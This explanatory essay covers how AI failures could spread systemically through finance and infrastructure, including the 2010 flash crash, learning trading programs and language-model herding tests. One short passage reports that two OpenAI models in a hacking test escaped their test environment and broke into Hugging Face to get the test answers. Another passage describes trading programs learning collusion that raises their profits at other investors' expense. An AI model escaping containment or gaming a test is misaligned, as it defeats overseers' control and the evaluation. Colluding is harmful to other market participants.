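# How AI failures could spread through finance, the economy, society and defence

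## What makes a failure systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a disturbance in one firm or device will impair a whole system, such as finance. Economists use the idea to explain why one bank's collapse can endanger other banks that had looked sound. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because banks, power companies, telephone networks and armed forces rely on each other and have begun to rely on AI systems.

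In a hypothetical chain of failures, an AI system that balances a regional power grid misreads a faulty sensor and cuts the supply to a large city. The mobile network runs on batteries for a few hours and then drops out. Card terminals can no longer reach the banks, so payments stop, and companies waiting for money miss their own payments. Lenders in other cities cannot tell whether a borrower has a technical problem or has run out of money, so they stop lending to companies in either position. An air base that leases civilian telephone lines loses contact with its suppliers.

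Economists have described parts of this chain as a real possibility. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, warn that a failure in an AI system governing the energy grid or a telecom network could paralyse digital payments and trading platforms and quickly cause a financial crisis. They wrote for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics, describes the step from payments to lending: when markets are already under stress, people take a missing payment as a sign of trouble at the bank rather than as a computer fault.

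Failures have also spread between sectors without any AI. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri knocked out part of Texas's natural gas production. Gas-fired power generation failed next, then the wider power system, the water supply and the petrochemical industry, as *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* recounts. People died, and no single operator was responsible for the whole sequence.

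Size alone does not make a failure systemic. Danielsson points out that firms and infrastructure operators contain most cyber attacks, and that even costly ones usually fall short of the systemic bar. What counts is whether the rest of the system keeps working. (European AI law gives "systemic risk" a legal meaning of its own.)

### Cascades and common causes

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes the next, as in Texas. In a common-cause failure, several things fail at once because of a shared weakness, and none of the failures causes another. The drilling-industry glossary entry *Common Cause Failure*, from IADC Lexicon, reproduces an international standard that requires this last condition, saying the failures "are not consequences of each other". *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, cites an older test with the same effect, under which every failure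 must be "first-in-line", meaning that the shared cause hit it directly.

The same AI fault can cause either a common-cause failure or a cascade. If a hundred banks use one fraud-detection model and a bad update makes it reject honest payments, all hundred fail their customers at once. This is a common-cause failure, because no bank has harmed another. If only one bank uses the model, the harm can spread as a cascade when the bank's corporate customers cannot pay their suppliers and the suppliers cannot pay their staff.

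Common-cause failures and cascading failures are easy to confuse. Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, in *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, note that both produce many failures within a short time and that both go back to a root cause. But they call for different remedies. To prevent common-cause failures, engineers try to remove whatever the components share. Electropedia's *diversity* (2014), an entry in the international electrical vocabulary, defines diversity as having two or more different ways of achieving the same objective and names it as a defence against common-cause failure. Identical spares don't provide this defence. If a bank keeps a second copy of the same fraud model, for example, both copies will reject the same payments.

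Engineers can guard against a cascade by changing the connections between components rather than the components themselves. *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure* likewise describes barriers against cascades as ones that interrupt the path along which a failure travels. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, call this decoupling and list physical separation, safety distances and redundancy among the means. Even an identical spare is worth having against a cascade. For example, a hospital's backup generator works when the grid has failed, regardless of who made it. In financial markets, a circuit breaker does a similar job by automatically halting trading when prices move too far, so that people who are selling because others are selling have time to stop.

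Neither remedy can replace the other. Ten banks using different models can still fail in sequence if each has lent heavily to the next, and barriers between firms achieve little once a shared update has disabled all of them. Real events can also involve both kinds of failure, as when a severe storm hits several infrastructures directly while failures spread between them. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes a scheme by the researcher Peerenboom that includes another possibility, in which a disruption in one infrastructure worsens an unrelated disruption in another.

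### Ten firms, and one failure that causes others

Simple arithmetic shows how much the difference matters. Suppose ten firms each use an AI model that fails on 1% of days. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day, whether the firms use ten unrelated models or share one, because averages add up even when failures happen together.

The chance that all ten firms fail on the same day depends on whether they share a model. With independent models, it is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, and the average wait for such a day is around twenty million times the age of the universe. With one shared model, it is 1 in 100, so such a day comes three or four times a year.

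With the shared model, incidents happen on fewer days, but each one stops all ten firms. At least one firm is in trouble on about 9.6% of days with independent models, compared with 1% with the shared model. A supervisor who counted only the days with an incident would therefore prefer the monoculture, that is, reliance by many organisations on the same model, software or supplier. That count leaves out how serious each incident is. If one firm's service stops, its customers can go to the other nine, but they have no alternative if all ten stop.

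Full independence is an optimistic assumption. Reliability engineers model partial dependence with a "beta factor", the share of each component's failures that come from a common cause. Xie and colleagues set it at 0.1 in their worked examples. At that value, a shared fault would hit all ten firms on about 1 day in 1,000. That is a tenth of the rate under a full monoculture, but still far above the 1 in 10²⁰ expected under full independence. Buying from different suppliers may not reduce the risk even that much. Danielsson argues that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, learn from much the same data as the closed products of the largest laboratories.

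The expected size of a cascade depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, counting the initial failure, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. This total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 20 when R is 0.95. The increase from 0.9 to 0.95 would be hard to detect in advance, yet it doubles the expected number of failures. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the expected total to 5, which has the same effect as halving the number of initial failures.

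We can think of R as the number of firms that depend on the failed one, multiplied by the chance that each fails as a result. If nine firms depend on it and each has a 10% chance of failing, R is 0.9. With a tenth firm, R reaches 1 and the formula no longer works, because each round of failures produces, on average, another round of the same size, and the sum has no finite limit. Most such cascades still die out by chance, often after a few steps, but a few grow so large that the average size is infinite.

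When R is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of firms or somebody stops it, but not every cascade does. If the number of further failures that each failure causes varies randomly around an average of 1.5, following a Poisson distribution, about 42% of cascades end on their own. A few disturbances that died out are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

Both examples simplify heavily, and the fixed R is probably the worse simplification. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* characterizes a cascade as a series of failures that weakens the system and makes further failures more and more likely. R would then rise during the cascade, and might start below 1 but exceed it partway through.

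### Perrow's normal accidents

Estimating R requires knowing what depends on what. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, studied accidents in which nobody knew this. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and published his theory in the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

*Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the four interacted in a way that no one had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made the situation worse by doing what they had been trained to do. Over half of the reactor core melted, and Perrow believed the whole core could have melted without the insight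 of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

He explained such accidents by two separate properties, complexity and tight coupling. He called a system complex when its parts can interact in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Feedback loops, shared connections and indirect information all contribute to complexity. Coupling is the degree to which one part of a system depends on another, and it is tight when there is little time or slack to intervene. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed and there are few substitutes.

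A dam is tightly coupled but simple. When it fails, people understand what has gone wrong but can't stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so when a lecturer falls ill, another takes the class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Small faults combine in ways that confuse the staff, and the consequences spread before anyone has worked out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even though they are rare.

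These two properties require conflicting kinds of management. Fast, tightly coupled processes need central control, because only those at the top can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions need people on the spot with the authority to improvise. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict short of massive redesign. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) favours modularity, which divides a system into parts that can fail separately, and would abandon systems with catastrophic potential that can't be divided this way. Adding safety devices is less certain to help. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Perrow summarises in the encyclopedia entry, argued that redundancy may do more harm than good.

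Perrow's theory fits AI in at least one respect. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as moving money or running software, rather than only answering questions. A company that replaces a clerk with an agent tightens the coupling in Perrow's sense, because it removes the delay in which the clerk might have noticed something odd.

Perrow applied the label "normal accident" more sparingly than many people who borrow it. He counted an accident as normal only if everyone involved had tried hard to be safe. He ruled out Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, and later Fukushima, whose operator admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his account, ordinary component failures, which better management could prevent, are vastly more common than normal accidents. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience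 and safety goals at every level can keep even dangerous systems safe. Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory inadequate.

Some organisational scholars have read the collapse of the American mortgage market in the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident. Perrow (2010) disagreed in *The meltdown was not an accident*, arguing that financial elites knew they could harm their firms, their clients and the public, and that complexity and coupling only made the deception easier and the consequences more extensive. The dispute matters for AI because complexity is a convenient excuse for failure. If engineers or regulators warned of a failure and the company went ahead anyway, the failure was not a normal accident, however complicated the software.

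### Five sources of systemic risk in finance

Finance has the most developed account of how trouble spreads. Cecchetti and colleagues group the sources of systemic risk into five categories and trace all five partly to incentives. Deposit insurance and central bank support cushion failures, and limited liability caps owners' losses, so institutions take more risk than is good for everyone else.

An institution has a liquidity mismatch when its creditors can demand their money at once but its own money is in assets it cannot sell quickly. A bank, for example, uses deposits to fund long-term loans. Depositors normally pay no attention to the bank's health, but if something alarms them they all withdraw together, and even a sound bank cannot pay everyone on the same day. Institutions have a common exposure when many of them face the same risk, such as a wave of mortgage defaults. The exposure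 can be indirect, as when one fund's fire sale (forced selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell) reduces the value of what everybody else holds.

Interconnectedness is the web of claims between institutions. In one simple form, the institutions stand in a line and each default hits the next in a cascade. In another, they surround one large hub, and trouble at the hub reaches all of them at once. Lack of substitutability means that a critical service has very few suppliers, as with the Visa and Mastercard networks. Cecchetti and colleagues add the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 (which they misdate to July 2025), when a faulty security update disabled millions of Windows devices. Leverage is the use of borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. When prices fall, indebted investors have to sell, and their selling lowers prices again.

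The advisers then ask which features of AI could worsen each source. A shorter note under the same title, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, singles out five features: the small number of AI suppliers, the uniformity of models, the difficulty of monitoring them, excessive trust and speed. The main matches, with "opacity" standing for the monitoring problem and for the related risk that AI helps people conceal what they do, look like this:

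| Source of systemic risk | AI features that could worsen it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquidity mismatch | Opacity, excessive trust, uniform models | An error comes to light in a model that people trusted without understanding it; they abandon it together and withdraw or sell |
| Common exposure | Uniform models, excessive trust, speed | Firms that follow the same output hold similar positions and react at the same moment |
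| Interconnectedness | Few suppliers, opacity, excessive trust | One supplier becomes a hub for many firms; indirect links, through the clients of clients, stay out of sight |
| Lack of substitutability | Few suppliers, excessive trust | A rival model costs too much to build and switching is expensive; users have stopped consulting other sources |
| Leverage | Uniform models, speed, opacity | Indebted investors respond alike and faster, so each fall in prices forces more selling |

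The report's example of opacity is the insurer AIG, a case that did not involve AI. By 2008 AIG had become a counterparty to much of the financial system, and those counterparties could not see most of its other exposures. When AIG got into difficulty, they hurried to close their positions.

These matches are the judgement of four economists, not measurements. The report's full table sets eleven existing features of AI and two speculative ones against the five sources, and each entry is a yes or no. The difficulty of monitoring AI ranks first because it matches all five sources. The executive summary presents the features "in order of importance", but the body of the report acknowledges that the table does not show how intense any of the risks is, and that a feature matching two sources could be more dangerous than one matching four.

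Cecchetti and colleagues are also fairly calm about the risk. They observe that model monoculture is old, since risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers of risk-management systems already hold more than half of that market. Sudden crashes caused by fast trading have so far done limited damage to the financial system. They think the risk lies in how firms choose to deploy AI, and they conclude, with some qualifications, that regulators' existing tools will suffice if they are recalibrated somewhat.

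Danielsson is more worried, and he objects to the method. He writes that the state of the system matters more than the size of the shock, so a list of triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk. A cyber attack that would be an expensive nuisance on a calm day would have made a crisis worse on 16 March 2020, when investors were scrambling for cash at the start of the pandemic. In the earlier arithmetic, R is low on most days and high on a few, and experience from the calm days gives false comfort about the others. Trust in AI has the same problem, because people learn to rely on a model in normal times, but it performs worst in rare extremes, for which its training data hold few examples.

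He adds that supervisors are likely to end up using the same few models as the banks. If the model misses a weakness, the banks and their supervisor will both miss it, and everyone may take their matching reports as evidence that nothing is wrong. The ESRB advisers' table has no separate entry for this risk, which may be the strongest reason to care about monoculture, since it leaves supervisors unable to catch the failure.

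AI could also steady the market. Danielsson allows that a system may hold its assets or buy more if it calculates that a shock is survivable. In VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, the outcome depends on the severity of the event, the objectives that people give the AI and how others respond. Either way, according to the column, stress that once took days or weeks to unfold can now do so in minutes or hours.

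### Where AI itself has failed

Much of the evidence about these links comes from events in which no AI system failed. These events show how a link behaves under stress, but not whether AI would make it behave worse. Conventional trading programs took part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Depositors used phones, not AI, in the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank. The CrowdStrike outage began with a faulty software update, and the problems at data centres in the Gulf and in Virginia involve the buildings and electricity that AI depends on. Lenders who financed the AI investment boom could lose their money even if every model worked as its makers intended. The two European laws on technological risk are attempts to prevent failures, not examples of them.

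AI systems make the decisions in the experiments with AI traders, the tests of agents that move deposits and the simulated wars, but the money and weapons are imaginary, so the results may not hold in real markets and wars. The clearest case of AI doing harm outside a laboratory is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Danielsson's account, two OpenAI models in a test of hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the platform over the internet to get the test's answers, with no human directing them. He calls it the first known attack of its kind and attributes the autonomy to the whole deployed system, meaning the models and the tools, data and permissions that people had connected to them.

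## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. No AI system failed. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules that people had written, and they did not learn. The AI Incident Database's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) nevertheless lists the crash as an incident, and it is a well-documented case of automated selling that spread from one market to another until a very short halt interrupted it. (Programs that do learn may behave differently, and researchers have begun to test them in simulated markets.)

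Most of this section is based on *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report published in September 2010 by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). All times are Eastern.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already worried about Greece's finances. The SEC's chair told Congress the following week that the Dow Jones index was down 161 points, or about 1.5%, at 2:00 p.m. By 2:40 the broader S&P 500 was down 4.35%, according to slides that CFTC and SEC staff (2010) presented later that month.

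At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, and it trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The company owned shares and wanted protection against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that other reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial.

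The company used a program instructed only to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the company had used a mixture of human traders and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency trading firms were among the first buyers. Their programs trade very often but hold little at any moment. Together, the firms built up only about 3,300 contracts before they began to sell. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, competing with the fund company for the same few buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

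The firms then began passing contracts to each other, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

The fall had already reached the stock market by then. SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange), holds the shares in the S&P 500, so its price and the E-mini's should move together. When the E-mini became slightly cheaper, arbitrageurs bought it while selling SPY or the underlying shares. These trades are normally useful because they keep prices consistent, but on 6 May they carried the selling from Chicago into the stock market. SPY fell by more than 6% between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

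At 2:45:28 the CME's automatic safeguard, described in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's computer checked whether a run of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range, six index points in either direction for the E-mini. If so, it stopped completing trades but kept accepting new orders, changes and cancellations. It then held an auction to find a reopening price, as it did at the start of each day. The pause gave buyers time to arrive and stopped each sale from triggering the next, without putting any money into the market.

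Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to rise, followed by SPY. The fund company's program kept selling as prices recovered.

Many individual shares were still falling. Large price moves had breached the internal limits of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, which paused their trading systems. Staff then checked whether the data were real and how much their firm could afford to lose. Some firms returned with worse prices, and others withdrew. Meanwhile, orders kept arriving from small investors to sell if a price dropped below a certain level. For some of these orders, the only bids available were "stub quotes", prices such as a penny that dealers posted to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept.

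*High-Frequency Trading* (Korsmo, 2014) recounts that Procter & Gamble's shares fell 36% in under four minutes and recovered in less than one. Shares in Accenture, a consultancy, fell from $40 to a penny within seconds, while some other shares traded at $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors and dealers made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08, and the main indices closed about 3% down on the day.

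After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel trades made at least 60% away from the proper price. Trades with smaller errors stood, so someone who had sold at half the proper price, for example, bore the loss.

### How resales speeded up the selling

The fund company's program used trading volume as a sign of how much selling the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, but on 6 May much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands among high-frequency firms. Each resale raised the volume, so the program sold more in the next minute, which gave the firms more to resell. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014), a set of lecture slides, describes this loop.

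A simple model shows how strong the loop could become. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, and each contract that the program sells leads to k trades in all, counting the original sale and every resale. Volume in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

and it settles at B/(1 − 0.09k) as long as 0.09k is below 1. With no resales, k is 1 and volume settles at about 1.1 times B. If each contract changes hands six times, volume is about 2.2 times B, so the program sells twice as fast although no new investor has arrived to buy. At ten times it is 10B, and above about eleven it grows without limit. The term 0.09k does the same work as R in the arithmetic of cascades.

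Nobody has published a value of k for that afternoon, and the model ignores the other sellers. But it does show that a program that sells 9% of volume and firms that resell quickly can each be harmless alone, yet cause harm together if the program treats the firms' trades as demand from real investors.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale in an already weak market caused the crash, and that the programs responding to the sale made it worse. The day after they published, the exchange, CME Group (2010), objected that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the fund company accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

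These figures are consistent with the regulators' finding that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and sold the other 40,000 during the recovery. The disagreement is over what the figures mean. The program's share of trading volume is a poor measure of its selling pressure, because so much of that volume came from contracts being resold.

 

The 35,000 contracts are better compared with what the middlemen could hold. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade by account, found that the combined holdings of all short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days they studied. The rest had to go to investors willing to keep them, and those investors wanted a lower price. Still, the exchange was partly right, because longer-term sellers as a group sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and more than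 half of that selling came from other sellers.

The role of the high-frequency firms is less clear. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by "demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants", meaning that they took the last good offers at a given price before slower traders could reach them. The abstract of the published paper makes the narrower claim that the firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues show that the firms tended to buy in the same seconds that prices rose and sell in the same seconds that prices fell, on the calm days as well as on 6 May. A program can therefore make a crash worse without changing its behaviour, and testing it on ordinary days would not reveal the danger.

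In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, he had used a program to keep large sell orders in the market for more than two hours. The CFTC said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

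CME Group said it would look at any new information, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. But it also maintained that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash (CME Group, 2015). This is hard to reconcile with the regulators' joint report, whose account of the crash begins with a sale of futures. IHS Markit's opinion piece *A looter, yes. But the cause of the Flash Crash...Noooo* accepted that Sarao had manipulated prices but mainly blamed weak and poorly coordinated circuit breakers.

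Sarao's guilty plea did not establish that he caused the crash, since spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows. He had switched his program off by about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and had used similar methods on many days when nothing dramatic happened. His orders may have made a fragile market a little more fragile, but that does not replace the regulators' explanation.

### Why the damage stayed inside the markets

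No bad loan or bankrupt company caused the crash, so little needed repair once buyers returned. The crash also happened more than an hour before the market closed, so the extreme prices had gone by the time funds used closing prices to value their holdings. Share trades took three business days to settle in 2010, which let the exchanges cancel those at the most extreme prices before shares and money changed hands.

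Banks therefore had little reason to doubt their borrowers, and payments continued. The outcome might have been worse if prices had hit bottom at 3:59 p.m., or if a large, heavily leveraged firm had been forced to sell at the low, and it was luck that neither happened.

### Circuit breakers since 2010, and their limits

The stock market already had a circuit breaker in 2010, but it did not halt trading that afternoon. Its first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell about 9.2% at its lowest point. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have halted trading.

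Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chair said that the exchanges were preparing a pause for individual shares. From June 2010, a move of 10% within five minutes halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes. This rule acted only after a bad trade had happened. From 2013, a system called limit up-limit down replaced it. The new system prevents bad trades by blocking any outside a moving band around the share's recent average price, typically 5% either way for large companies. It also pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

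The SEC also banned stub quotes and tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15, unless the falls happen late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

Circuit breakers work less well when related markets stop at different times. On 24 August 2015, the E-mini hit its 5% limit and the exchange paused it shortly before the stock market opened, according to the CFA Institute. That day, the new rules halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times. An arbitrageur cannot easily tell what a fund is worth when some of the shares it holds have stopped trading, so the halts helped keep some funds mispriced.

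National borders make coordination harder still. Currencies trade around the world, mostly between banks and other dealers, so no single exchange can halt all trading. When the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016, the CME paused its sterling futures, but trading continued elsewhere. Central bankers who reviewed the episode for the Bank for International Settlements found that the pause had probably made matters worse, because some dealers' programs relied on the futures price and withdrew from the market when it was unavailable.

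A circuit breaker can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell as the limit approached. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule.

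Even a well-designed pause only gives traders time to react. The pause in 2010 worked because there were willing buyers who needed a few seconds to respond. In March 2020 the American market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days, but prices kept falling for much of the month because investors had real reasons to expect losses from the pandemic.

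## Experiments with AI traders

Newer trading systems, unlike the programs behind the flash crash, can learn their own rules by trial and error, or use a large language model (an AI system trained on huge amounts of text) to read the news and choose a trade. If many firms used similar systems, they might all sell at once. Economists have tested this in simulated markets.

### How correlated orders add up

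Suppose N traders each place an order, which counts as positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. The orders average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of s. The correlation between any two traders' orders is r, which is 0 if they trade independently and 1 if they always place the same order. The variance of the total is N individual variances of s², plus a covariance of r s² for each of the N(N − 1) ways of pairing one trader with another:

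variance of the total = N s² [1 + (N − 1) r]

The square root of this is the typical imbalance between buying and selling. For 100 independent traders it is 10s, because most purchases and sales cancel out. At r = 0.3 it is about 55s.

The effect on prices can be much larger than this fivefold increase. Suppose other investors can absorb an imbalance of 30s before the price jumps. If the imbalance follows a normal distribution, independent traders exceed that limit in about 1 period in 370, while traders with a correlation of 0.3 exceed it in nearly 6 out of 10.

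As more traders join, the typical imbalance per trader shrinks towards zero if they are independent, but it never falls below s√r if they are correlated. Even a correlation too weak to notice between any two traders therefore matters in a large market. With 10,000 traders, a correlation of r = 0.01 makes the typical imbalance about ten times what it would be if they were independent.

The formula doesn't account for why the orders are correlated, though. If traders all buy because a company has found a cure for a disease, they move its share price to where it should be. Correlated orders are dangerous when traders share a mistake, or when they all need to sell and nobody is left to buy.

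### Collusion without communication

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied programs that trade by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating the profitable ones. According to Yang's (2025) slides on the paper, the programs use a simple method called Q-learning and trade in a repeated version of a 1985 market model by Albert Kyle, who later helped analyse the flash crash.

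In Kyle's model, a few traders know something about an asset's true value, while others trade for unrelated reasons. Whoever sets the price sees only the combined orders. A large order from an informed trader moves the price and reveals what the trader knows, so informed traders keep their orders a little smaller. Competition limits this restraint, because a rival can take whatever profit one of them leaves. If they all reduced their orders further, they would all earn more at the expense of other investors, and the price would reflect less of what they know.

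Dou and colleagues report that AI trading programs learned to sustain profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". In a 2023 draft, Dou, Goldstein and Ji described two ways this can happen, through the threat of punishment and through biased learning.

The programs punish greedy trading by reacting to the price. A program has no access to its rivals' orders, but it can detect when the price has moved further than restrained trading would explain. The programs then trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits. If a greedy order earns a program an extra 3 today but reduces its profit by 1 in each of the next ten rounds, a program that gives enough weight to profits in later rounds learns not to place it. Punishment stops working when unrelated orders move the price so much that the programs can't distinguish a rival's greedy order from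 noise.

Biased learning can make trading programs cautious without any threat of punishment. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a cautious order always earns 1, while an aggressive order earns 5 or loses 2 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. A program whose first aggressive order loses 2 ranks that option below the cautious one and stops trying it, so it never corrects the estimate. A program whose first aggressive order earns 5 keeps placing them, and later results correct its overestimate. Underestimates of aggressive orders therefore last longer than overestimates. (Programs also try some actions at random, which weakens the bias, but they usually do this less as they learn.) If every program learns this way, they all become cautious, and each profits from the others' caution.

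Biased learning resembles a common-cause failure because a shared flaw makes each program cautious independently of the others. Firms could probably reduce this effect by using different learning methods. That would have less effect on punishment, which depends on the programs reacting to each other.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's own abstract rules out any agreement. He has a point about the law, because a prosecutor who needs to prove an agreement would find none here. But other investors get the same poor prices whatever we call the behaviour.

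Collusion of this kind would make markets less fair and prices less informative, but it wouldn't cause a crash. It matters for systemic risk because it shows that separate programs can come to act together when only the price connects them. Danielsson applies the same idea to a crisis, in which one bank's system withdraws money from a market, the price moves, and other systems treat the move as information and follow. He thinks a monoculture makes them more likely to withdraw together than to absorb the shock.

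### A herding test for language models

Herding means that many traders or depositors act alike because they follow each other or the same signal. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested a narrower version, in which a trader ignores private information and follows the crowd. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

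In the experiment, eight traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the signal, traders state whether they would buy, sell or not trade for each colour. A computer then picks one trader, carries out that trader's choice and adjusts the price. Because traders commit to an answer for both colours, the experimenters can see who would ignore the signal, for example by buying whichever colour appears.

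Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. They ran three versions, which differed in how fast the price moved.

In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so a trader always does best to follow their own signal. The models bought on good news and sold on bad in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The figures rise to 90% and 65% if they include decisions that followed one signal and made no trade on the other. In the few cases where the models ignored their signals and still traded, they traded against the crowd.

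In the second version, copying others can be profitable. The price-setter thinks most trades are probably uninformed and so moves the price slowly, but a trader with a signal knows that nearly all of them are informed. After two purchases, the price is only about 58. A trader who works through the probabilities should value the asset at about 69 even after seeing a bad signal, and so should buy. The models never herded, although herding was the better choice more than a third of the time. They followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

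The third version held the price at 50 throughout. The models followed their signals in over 99% of decisions, and again did not herd when herding would have been profitable.

The models' independence came partly from a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the signal alone and ignored what earlier trades had revealed. For example, when the price had fallen to 15.52, one agent with a bad signal decided to buy because the signal alone implied a value of 30. Given the earlier trades, the right estimate was about 7.

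The models herded when Hansen and Lee told them in the prompt that herding was the best choice. With this prompt, the models in the slow-price version herded in 47% of decisions, out of the 82% where it was best, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. In the fixed-price version, they herded in most cases where it was profitable and in some where it was not.

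This is weaker evidence than it may seem that profit-seeking AI will herd, because the prompt told the models when herding would be profitable, which no bank knows in advance. But a bank that trains a model on past profits will reward herding wherever it worked, so models in commercial use may be less reluctant to herd than these models, which had no such training. By contrast, telling the models to act like a human driven partly by greed and fear made little difference.

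### Shared mistakes

A trader can pass this test and still move in step with everyone else. In the experiment, a computer draws a separate signal for each trader, so all eight signals are wrong only about 1 time in 15,000. If eight firms instead asked the same model to interpret the same company report, and the model was right 70% of the time, each firm would follow its own analysis and ignore the others, so none would be herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. But like the ten firms that shared one model, they would all fail together, in this case 30% of the time.

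Hansen and Lee's results contain two small examples of monoculture, though they say they did not set out to study it. In one round, every Claude 3.5 agent with a bad signal declined to trade at a price of 30, because each valued the asset from that signal alone. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 16, so they should have sold.

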